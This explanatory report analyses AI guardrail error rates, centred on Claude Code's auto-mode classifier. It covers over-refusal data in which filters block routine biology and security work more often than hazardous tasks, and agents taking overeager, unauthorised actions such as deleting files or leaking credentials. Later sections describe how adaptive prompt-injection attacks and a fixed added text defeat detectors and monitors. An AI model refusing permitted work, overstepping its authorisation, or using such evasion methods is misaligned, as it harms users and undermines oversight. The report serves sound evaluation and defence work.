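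A fairer comparison would include the best practical alternative, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have shown that prompts can be improved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Prompts could also include more detail about what a command will do. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain the command's effects. Better information helps automated reviewers too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested them on pairs of identical commands, one dangerous and one harmless. Reviewers that judged only the text blocked both alike, while one that observed the commands' effects blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones.

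For some failures, the right comparison is with limits on what the agent can access, rather than with a person or a classifier. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier has nothing unusual to detect when the instructions come from the user, and that only limits on file and network access would have helped. The company describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

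### How a default changes behaviour

A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm if people respond by delegating more. Suppose that a person misses a share h of dangerous actions and the classifier a share c. If the number of dangerous actions grows by a factor G after the switch, the classifier leaves fewer missed actions only while

G < h / c

| Comparison | Person's miss rate (h) | Classifier's miss rate (c) | Growth that cancels the benefit |
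|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, same commands | 86.4% | 11% | 7.8 times |
| Yan's manual approvers, March test of auto mode | 40.3% | 17% | 2.4 times |
| An invented careful reviewer, March test of auto mode | 10% | 17% | 0.6 times |

The middle row combines two different tests, so it is only a rough guide. In the last row, the classifier does worse even if people delegate no more than before.

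Delegation seems to increase. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, although these users chose the mode and may already have been more productive. An increase of that size would be far too small to cancel the benefit in the first two rows. But Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours, and an unattended agent can do more damage before anyone notices. Counting only refused prompts leaves out the protection from people who approve every prompt without reading it but may still be watching the agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because it had misunderstood the task.

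The default now covers many more people than it did in August. Anthropic planned to extend it to most Claude apps from late October. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

### One classifier for everyone

Every copy of a classifier tends to make the same mistakes, while people make different ones. If an attacker sends the same malicious instructions to 20 developers, each with a 13.6% chance of refusing the resulting command, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.864²⁰, or about 95%. That person might warn the others, whereas an attack that gets past a shared classifier could succeed against all 20 without anyone seeing a prompt. Attackers can also prepare, because OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and Claude Code will print its classifier's default rules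 on request.

A classifier shared by all users is also easier to repair. Anthropic could act on Apollo's findings once and protect every user, but it has no comparable way to make a tired developer more alert. The planted commands in the experiment tested only how the classifier compares with a distracted reviewer, not how well it holds up against people who study it.

### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This fits the view, because people may review more carefully when a mistake would be serious, and the classifier would then be less likely to outperform them.

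But it isn't clear that they pay more attention. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were also more likely to approve without looking (70%, against 43% of the rest).

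A team can use auto mode for routine work and write rules that still require a person's approval for actions such as changing a live database. Fewer prompts might leave people more attention for the ones that matter. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions, which suggests that they do read some requests. They may, however, reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. In Yan's experiment, people working with the automated reviewer still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that reached them.

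## The view that false alarms limit how strict a filter can be

Stefan Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit the usefulness of a security system more than misses do, because people who get too many alarms stop paying attention to them. Intrusion detection systems search a network's records for signs of a break-in and, like guardrails, look for a few harmful events among a huge number of harmless ones. On this view, a developer who wants a stricter guardrail has to show that catching the extra attacks justifies blocking more harmless use.

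### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. It has two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 67% |
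| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

As in the invented chat service, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson expected the network's one security officer to soon ignore an alarm that was right 2% of the time. The system would then prevent nothing, even though it detected every intrusion. He concluded that the false-alarm rate had to be around 1 in 100,000 events.

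In a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems raised 10 to 1,000 times too many false alarms, though a few came close to the target. He admitted that nobody had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He based his assumption about this on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants.

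Axelsson's figure doesn't carry over directly to a guardrail that blocks requests automatically, because such a guardrail doesn't depend on an officer's attention. Its false alarms instead burden the people whose harmless requests it blocks. But *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. Choosing between the two requires some estimate of how much harm each error does.

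### When blocking is worth the cost

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular case is harmful, given what the guardrail knows about it. Blocking the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore better when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

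If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the guardrail should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, so it can be right to block one that is almost certainly harmless.

A flagged exchange in the invented chat service has a 0.94% chance of being harmful. Blocking all the flagged exchanges is better than letting them all through if a miss costs more than about 105 false alarms. But 0.94% is an average, and the exchanges just above the threshold are less suspicious than the rest. A developer who is thinking of making the threshold stricter should look only at the additional cases it would flag. If π is the base rate, and the change raises the detection rate by ΔD and the false-alarm rate by ΔF, it pays when

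π × ΔD × C_FN > (1 − π) × ΔF × C_FP

At the service's base rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate by one percentage point is worth a one-point rise in the false alarm rate only if a miss is about 100,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### The two stages of auto mode

The published figures for Claude Code's auto mode allow a calculation of this kind: 8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses for the fast filter alone, against 0.4% and 17% with the slower check. Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous actions are, so suppose that one in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the results would be:

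| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | about 8,490 | 6.6 |
| Both stages | about 400 | 17 |
| Effect of the slower check | about 8,090 fewer | 10.4 more |

The slower check is therefore worth using unless one miss does more harm than roughly 780 false alarms. That number depends heavily on the assumed base rate, and would be about 77 if one action in 100 were dangerous and about 7,800 if one in 10,000 were. The increase in misses is also uncertain, because it comes from only about five of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, misses rose less, from 1.8% to 5.7%. If one action in 1,000 were such an attempt, the number would be about 2,070 false alarms.

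A false alarm does little harm here because the agent usually finds another way. If that takes ten seconds, 780 false alarms waste a little over two hours. Repairing a damaged production database could easily take longer, so by this estimate the fast filter alone might be the better choice.

But false alarms also affect whether people keep the protection on. With the fast filter alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach its limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 for both stages. Claude Code would then go back to asking the user, and some users would respond by turning the checks off. If dangerous actions are spread evenly among users, and just over 11% of users turned the checks off because of the fast filter, more than 17% of dangerous actions would be missed overall.

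Anthropic rejected another strict design for a similar reason. This version of the classifier was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

A developer who has decided how many false alarms to accept still has to find a threshold that gives that rate. Developers usually pick one that worked on test data, but the rate in use may be higher. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied it to language models that screen email for phishing and spam.

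1. Finish training the classifier and make no further changes.
2. Use it to score n examples that are known to be harmless and that played no part in its training.
3. For each new case, count how many of those examples scored at least as high. Call this number k.
4. Flag the case if (k + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

Bista and colleagues used 2,000 harmless emails, so for a false-alarm limit of 1%, the system flags a new email only if at most 19 of them scored as high or higher. If a new harmless email comes from the same mix as the 2,000, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 2,001, so its chance of being in the top 20 and getting flagged is just under 1%. Very low limits need many examples, because with n harmless examples the system can't flag anything at a limit below 1 / (n + 1). Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 would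 take at least 99,999.

With a target of 1%, the results were:

| Classifier | False alarms, usual method | False alarms, conformal | Detection, usual method | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The guarantee doesn't cover misses, as the GPT-4o result shows. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the nearest threshold that met the limit was far stricter about what to flag than necessary. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced finer scores, and detection reached 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms.

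The guarantee also weakens if harmless traffic changes after calibration, and the developer has to recalibrate whenever the classifier changes. In principle, a developer could run the same procedure on harmful examples to guarantee a miss rate. But that guarantee would hold only if future attacks resembled the examples, and attackers have an incentive to make theirs different.

### False alarms that fall on specialists

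Bista and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee fairness between groups either. If biologists sent 10,000 of the invented service's 10 million exchanges, the guardrail could block all of them and still have an overall false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

Evidence suggests that real guardrails often block specialists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom.

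Most refusals came from the AI companies' filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the filters reacted to vocabulary rather than danger. Axelsson pointed out that a detector that flags cases at random has equal detection and false-alarm rates. Most of these combinations did worse than that, refusing a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. However, the researchers chose harmless tasks that sound alarming and hazardous ones that don't, so the results don't show how well the filters stop open requests for help with a weapon.

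*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 protein-design requests, arranged in sets of three. The requests in each set described the same kind of task but targeted a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. To measure how well each model distinguished the requests, the researchers subtracted its refusal rate on the harmless requests from its rate on the riskiest. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and did not refuse more of the riskiest requests. Grok 4.20 had the best score, which implies that it refused at most about a fifth of the harmless requests. It also refused 15 separate requests that any model should refuse, every time it was asked.

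Even the riskiest requests in the main set had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them isn't clearly correct. Both benchmarks also come from companies that work on AI for biology and would benefit from looser filters. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Wintermute co-author Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

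Security researchers have similar complaints. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in April, Claude Code began blocking vulnerability analysis that it had helped with days before. AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude Code refusing to help a researcher analyse a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. These accounts don't show how common the problem is, but a false alarm that slows down someone defending against an attack may lead to the kind of harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent.

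### Different thresholds for verified users

The same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that only verified users receive dual-use answers, which could serve either research or an attack.

The cost rule explains why this could help. Suppose a request is 1,000 times as common in harmful use as in harmless use. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the request has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If verification cuts the base rate to 1 in 10 million, the chance falls to about 0.01%. If a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, the rule is to block requests with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the guardrail should block this request from the public and allow it from verified users. A false alarm probably also does more harm to a professional, which is another reason for a looser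 threshold.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that includes requests a model should refuse from the general public but answer for verified researchers.

Companies already work this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers and partners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

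| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

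Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked. Biologists have waited longer for access to the strongest models. In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that AI companies should rely on the judgment of research institutions instead of trying to infer intent from users' requests. It points out that most biological designs have no effect without laboratory work, which usually requires an institution anyway. But expertise doesn't prove good intent. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports five cases in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. A specialist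 who did intend harm could also do more with an answer than a novice could, so verification may lower the base rate of attacks while making each missed attack more harmful.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

For biological weapons, the cost rule can mean blocking almost everything. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and each miss has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of a miss is then $10 million, so the guardrail should block any exchange with more than a 1 in 10 million chance of being harmful. The average exchange in the invented service is 100 times more likely than that to be harmful, so following the rule would mean shutting down the whole service.

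A developer can avoid this limit by being very strict only on the dangerous subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A less capable model, Opus 5, answered the blocked requests, so most users got a worse answer rather than none. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

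However, a huge C_FN doesn't justify every stricter filter, because the rule multiplies C_FN by the number of extra attacks caught. If a stricter filter blocks more harmless biology requests and catches no more dangerous ones, as Weidener and colleagues' results suggest for Opus 4.7, no value of C_FN makes it worthwhile. False alarms can also cost far more than $1 if they delay a vaccine or a treatment. Those losses are about as hard to estimate as the cost of a disaster, so a developer applying the rule to biology still has to guess the most important numbers.

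### Reducing both errors

A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and misses. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmless biology and retrained Fable 5's classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but the company gives no miss rates, so it isn't clear whether misses rose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for both kinds of error. On SecureBio's benchmark, the Beam model refused far more high-risk requests than most of the comparison models and answered only slightly fewer harmless ones.

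Letting the model reason about a request might also help, but the evidence is mixed. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether each task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when they were asked only to do the work. But GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20%.

Developers may also use an improved classifier to offset the added risk of a more dangerous model instead of minimising false alarms. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking. Its safeguards still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

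## Whether measured miss rates hold against new attacks

A miss rate is measured on a particular set of harmful cases. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of one set, 11% of another and 7% of a third, and a company can't tell from these figures what the classifier will miss on the company's own systems next month. People who trust a published rate and people who dismiss it may both accept that the developer measured it correctly, but they disagree about whether it predicts future misses.

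A rate can fail to carry over for several reasons:

- The harmful cases in real use differ from those in the test, even though nobody is trying to defeat the classifier.
- Some harmful actions never reach the classifier.
- An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

Adaptive attackers don't matter if the only danger is an agent's honest mistakes, but different traffic and unchecked actions can affect any guardrail.

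### The same classifier on different cases

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta trained to recognise harmful content, on two sets of cases involving agents. The first contained 60 hand-picked proposed actions. The second came from AgentDojo and combined 97 ordinary user requests with 35 goals an attacker might plant.

| Test set | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
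|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked actions | 15% | 9% |
| AgentDojo instructions | 46% | 10% |

If a company moved Llama Guard 3 from one kind of case to the other, misses would triple, perhaps without the company noticing, while false alarms would barely change.

The 46% is only about 16 of 35 injections, and this was arguably an unfair test of the classifier because it received only the text of each instruction, not whether the user or an attacker had written it. A request to send someone an email can be harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when an attacker has written it.

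Ray tested how much this information matters with 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted content in the other. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored both versions the same in the rest. Part of Llama Guard 3's miss rate may therefore come from missing context, and a measured rate should carry over better if the classifier receives the same information in use as in the test.

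A published miss rate can also be too pessimistic because test cases differ from real ones. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% miss rate on Apollo's deliberately difficult attacks as the rate on real traffic.

### Actions that bypass the classifier

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent stress test of auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's general aim was always clear, but many requests were vague about which items the agent was allowed to act on. Each environment also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone.

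The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were dangerous. Auto mode allowed 115 of the dangerous actions, a miss rate of 81%.

| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, not checked | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

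Anthropic exempted edits in the project folder because checking routine ones would slow the agent down and because developers can review them through version control, which records every change. Ji and colleagues think this review is less reassuring when an agent works unattended.

If a share s of dangerous actions skip the classifier, and the classifier misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

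s + (1 − s) × m

In this test, 51 of the 142 dangerous actions (s = 36%) were edits that the classifier did not check, so even a perfect classifier would have left an overall miss rate of 36%. Most of the 81% miss rate came from the dangerous actions that the classifier did check, of which it missed 70.3%.

The 36% also depends heavily on how the test was built. All but two of the dangerous edits came from one task, deleting stored files. The agent often couldn't find the usual command for this, so it edited a file in the project folder that listed the simulated storage's contents. With real cloud storage, editing a local list usually wouldn't delete anything. Without that task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 dangerous actions, or 64%. The gap is more serious for projects whose files control live systems, such as server configurations. Anthropic's documentation from December 2026 still exempts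 most edits in the project folder.

A classifier can also check a command without information about its effects. *Shall We Approve?* describes two such cases from a test of auto mode in which a different model replaced the deployed classifier. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote some of the project's source code. In the other, a command the user requested also deleted three database tables. Auto mode allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had asked for. A reviewer that first observed the commands' effects in a sandbox blocked both.

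### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Ji and colleagues say that their result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% and doesn't show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The two tests used different tasks and different definitions of a dangerous action.

Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from its employees' ordinary work, and someone had noticed each of them. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side. They treated a request as covering only items with the right ticket number, owner and environment, and counted an action as dangerous if it affected anything else. Cancelling a colleague's job with a nearly identical name would count as dangerous, even if the command looked routine. The classifier would struggle to catch this because it never receives the command output that would show who owns each job.

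The labels seem fairly reliable. Claude Opus labeled each action using the rule, and a person who independently checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

Either figure could be the better guide for a team, depending on what it asks its agents to do. Fixing a bug in the user's own project is closer to the tasks in Anthropic's sample, while "cleaning up" a cluster shared with 50 colleagues is closer to those in Ji's stress test. Nobody has published the real proportions, but if a tenth of a company's dangerous actions resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, the overall miss rate would be about 23%.

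In the stress test, the same agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with all permission checks off. Only tasks that involved restarting services improved, from 43.8% to 59.4%. In higher-risk environments, such as live production systems, the classifier missed 74.7% of dangerous actions, compared with 88.1% elsewhere, but its false-alarm rate was nearly four times as high (34.8% against 9.2%). It seems to have flagged actions of all kinds more readily in those environments without getting much better at distinguishing what the user had authorised from what they had not.

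These results are for auto mode as it was in April, tested with one model and simulated tools. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings, and nobody has published a repeat of the test.

### Attackers who adapt

In the stress test, nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Ray's study includes a simple example of what can happen when someone does. Ray added the same short piece of text, chosen in advance, to each of the 35 AgentDojo injections and gave them to 11 language models acting as classifiers. For eight of the 11, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, went from missing 23% to missing 80%. (The results for the other three were inconclusive.)

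This matters for any guarantee that a developer gets from conformal calibration on known attacks. For a task of H steps in which the chance of any miss should be at most δ, the developer would limit the miss rate at each step to δ / H. But if an attacker can reword attacks so that the miss rate rises by up to η at each step, Ray shows that the guarantee weakens to

δ + H × η

With ten steps and δ = 5%, the developer would allow a 0.5% miss rate per step. An attacker who could add two percentage points to that rate would raise the guaranteed limit from 5% to 25%. The developer could compensate with a stricter threshold, but only if η were known and smaller than 0.5 percentage points. Ray's one fixed addition raised most of the miss rates by at least 20 percentage points.

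In the best-known study of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

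Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors, which makes them the closest to the guardrails discussed here. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, first with a fixed, published attack and then with an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per scenario. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the results were:

| Detector | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts needed | Harmless tasks completed |
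|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it on, the agent completed only about half as many harmless tasks as it did without a detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would resist attacks as well at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

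The adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a detector and in 49% to 81% with one. The fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector, so a developer who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

These percentages are the share of scenarios in which at least one of an adaptive attack's attempts worked, not miss rates per attempt, so a detector could stop most attempts and still fail in 94% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In its PromptGuard challenge, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Yet in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attacked, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

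### Advantages that real attackers may lack

After each attempt, the automated search received the detector's verdict and confidence score and the agent's response, which showed when it was getting closer. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as they happened, and the website told them whether they had succeeded. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't see any of this, and may never learn whether an agent read the page.

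Nasr and colleagues also put no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results therefore don't refute the view that attacker effort matters more than the miss rate. The detectors did raise the median number of attempts the search needed, from 13 to between 21 and 46. That increase is a small obstacle for an attacker who can practise freely, but it could stop one whose account is closed after ten flagged requests.

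How much an attacker can practise depends on the product. Anyone can download PromptGuard and attack a private copy as often as they like. Someone who wants to attack Claude Code's users can buy a subscription and test attacks on their own computer. A bank's internal assistant is harder to practise on, although an attacker could build something similar and hope that the same attacks work on both.

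Attackers don't always need to know how a defence works, either. MELON, another of the 12 defences, relies on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. The search succeeded against one model protected by MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about the check, and in 95% with a full description.

The study doesn't show that every guardrail will fail this badly. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers, and the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because in most of their scenarios an injection couldn't have changed the agent's plan. They also didn't test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. People paid to attack those classifiers were already adapting their methods over thousands of hours, so the results are less open to this objection than a miss rate on a fixed set of prompts.

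### Outside attacks on auto mode

The 720 failed injection attempts that Anthropic reported in August 2026 were a stronger test than a set of old, published attacks. Trajectory Labs, which ran the test, kept its 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic, so the attacks were new to every model tested. But it had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested, so no tested model faced an attacker who was adapting to it.

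Independent researchers soon found attacks that worked. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported on 12 August that untrusted code had run in six of ten trials with auto mode on. Two weeks later Johann Rehberger, whom Willison considers one of the most credible researchers in the field, published the attack on auto mode described earlier. It worked in three of five runs. One version of a variant also worked in three of five, and another in four of five. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to establish a general success rate.

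Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Anthropic described auto mode as a best-effort classifier and said that the real security boundary was isolation and control of network access. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* noted that the company had not publicly addressed the finding.

Trajectory Labs recorded zero successes in 720 attempts, all drawn from a fixed collection of attacks. Rehberger's ten successes in 15 attempts show how reliably a few chosen methods worked once he had found them. Zero successes on a fixed collection therefore can't rule out a method that works more than half the time. Anthropic more or less concedes this in its reply, since a company that relies on isolation as the boundary doesn't need the classifier's miss rate to hold against every new attack.

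The choice of attacks also affects measured miss rates for other kinds of classifier. In November 2026, AISI found that one monitor's measured miss rate rose from under 1% to as much as 23% when the attacks were better selected.

### A test for one deployment

A company that wants to know its own miss rate needs a test built around its own system. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences, and it regards competitions between human attackers as a key way to find out how a defence would hold up. Nasr and colleagues add that the attackers should know every detail of the defence. Combined with what Ray and Ji found, this suggests the following test for a company that uses a coding agent:

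1. Collect a random sample of the agent's real actions, including those that skip the classifier, and have people who know the systems label the dangerous ones. Count a dangerous action as missed if nothing stopped it, whatever route it took.
2. Run the same tasks with the guardrail on and off.
3. Give skilled attackers a working copy of the whole system, a description of its defences and at least as much time and feedback as the most capable attacker the company expects to face. Count an attack as successful only if it causes the harm.
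4. Repeat the best attacks many times on new tasks to find out how reliable they are.
5. Repeat the test when the model, the classifier or the agent's permissions change.

Comparing runs with the guardrail on and off is necessary because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 AgentDojo tasks both ways. With a strict guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a more lenient one, the numbers were 29 and 22, a net reduction of only seven successful attacks. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the agent didn't behave identically every time, but a test that only scored recorded actions would have missed them.

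If the attackers in the test find a method that works reliably within their budget, the company knows that its published miss rate doesn't hold. If they fail, the company can reasonably rely on that result against similar attackers, but not against a government with a hundred times the budget. A company worried only about honest mistakes doesn't need the attackers. It could get a usable miss rate from a large enough sample of its agent's real actions, and that rate would stay usable until the agent or the work changed.

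## How much testing a low miss rate requires

The lower the miss rate a developer wants to claim, the more attacks it needs to test. A guardrail that misses 2% of attacks has about a 13% chance of stopping all 100 attacks in a test, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that miss rate. To support the claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 gets through, a developer needs thousands of tests without a miss.

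### The zero-miss rule

Suppose that a guardrail misses a share m of attacks, and that the test attacks are independent random draws from the attacks it will face in use. (An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption.) The chance of getting through n tests without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of m, a clean run is good evidence that the true miss rate is lower than that. The 95% upper bound on m is therefore the solution of

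(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3 / n

A test with one or two misses can support the same claim, but it has to be longer:

| Claim | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | about 470 | about 630 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
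| Miss rate below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A guardrail's true miss rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.05% would have a 78% chance of missing at least one attack in 2,995 tests. To have a 90% chance of missing none, its true miss rate would have to be about 0.0035%.

Real harmful cases are hard to collect in these numbers. One exchange in 100,000 is harmful in the invented chat service, so finding 2,995 of them would mean checking about 300 million exchanges, thirty times the service's traffic. Checking only the flagged exchanges wouldn't help, because the misses are all among the unflagged ones. Developers therefore mostly test on artificial attacks, and the bound then applies only to attacks like those.

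### Intervals for auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on only 52 real overeager actions because, for each one, Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the published figures, calculated with Wilson's standard formula for proportions.

| Measure | Approximate count | Reported rate | 95% interval |
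|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions missed, both stages | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Overeager actions missed, fast filter alone | 3 or 4 of 52 | 6.6% | 2% to 18% |
| Artificial data theft missed, both stages | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Harmless actions blocked, both stages | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The 6.6% can't be a simple count, because 3 of 52 is 5.8% and 4 of 52 is 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same action. More runs would reduce that noise but wouldn't add actions, so the interval would stay about as wide.

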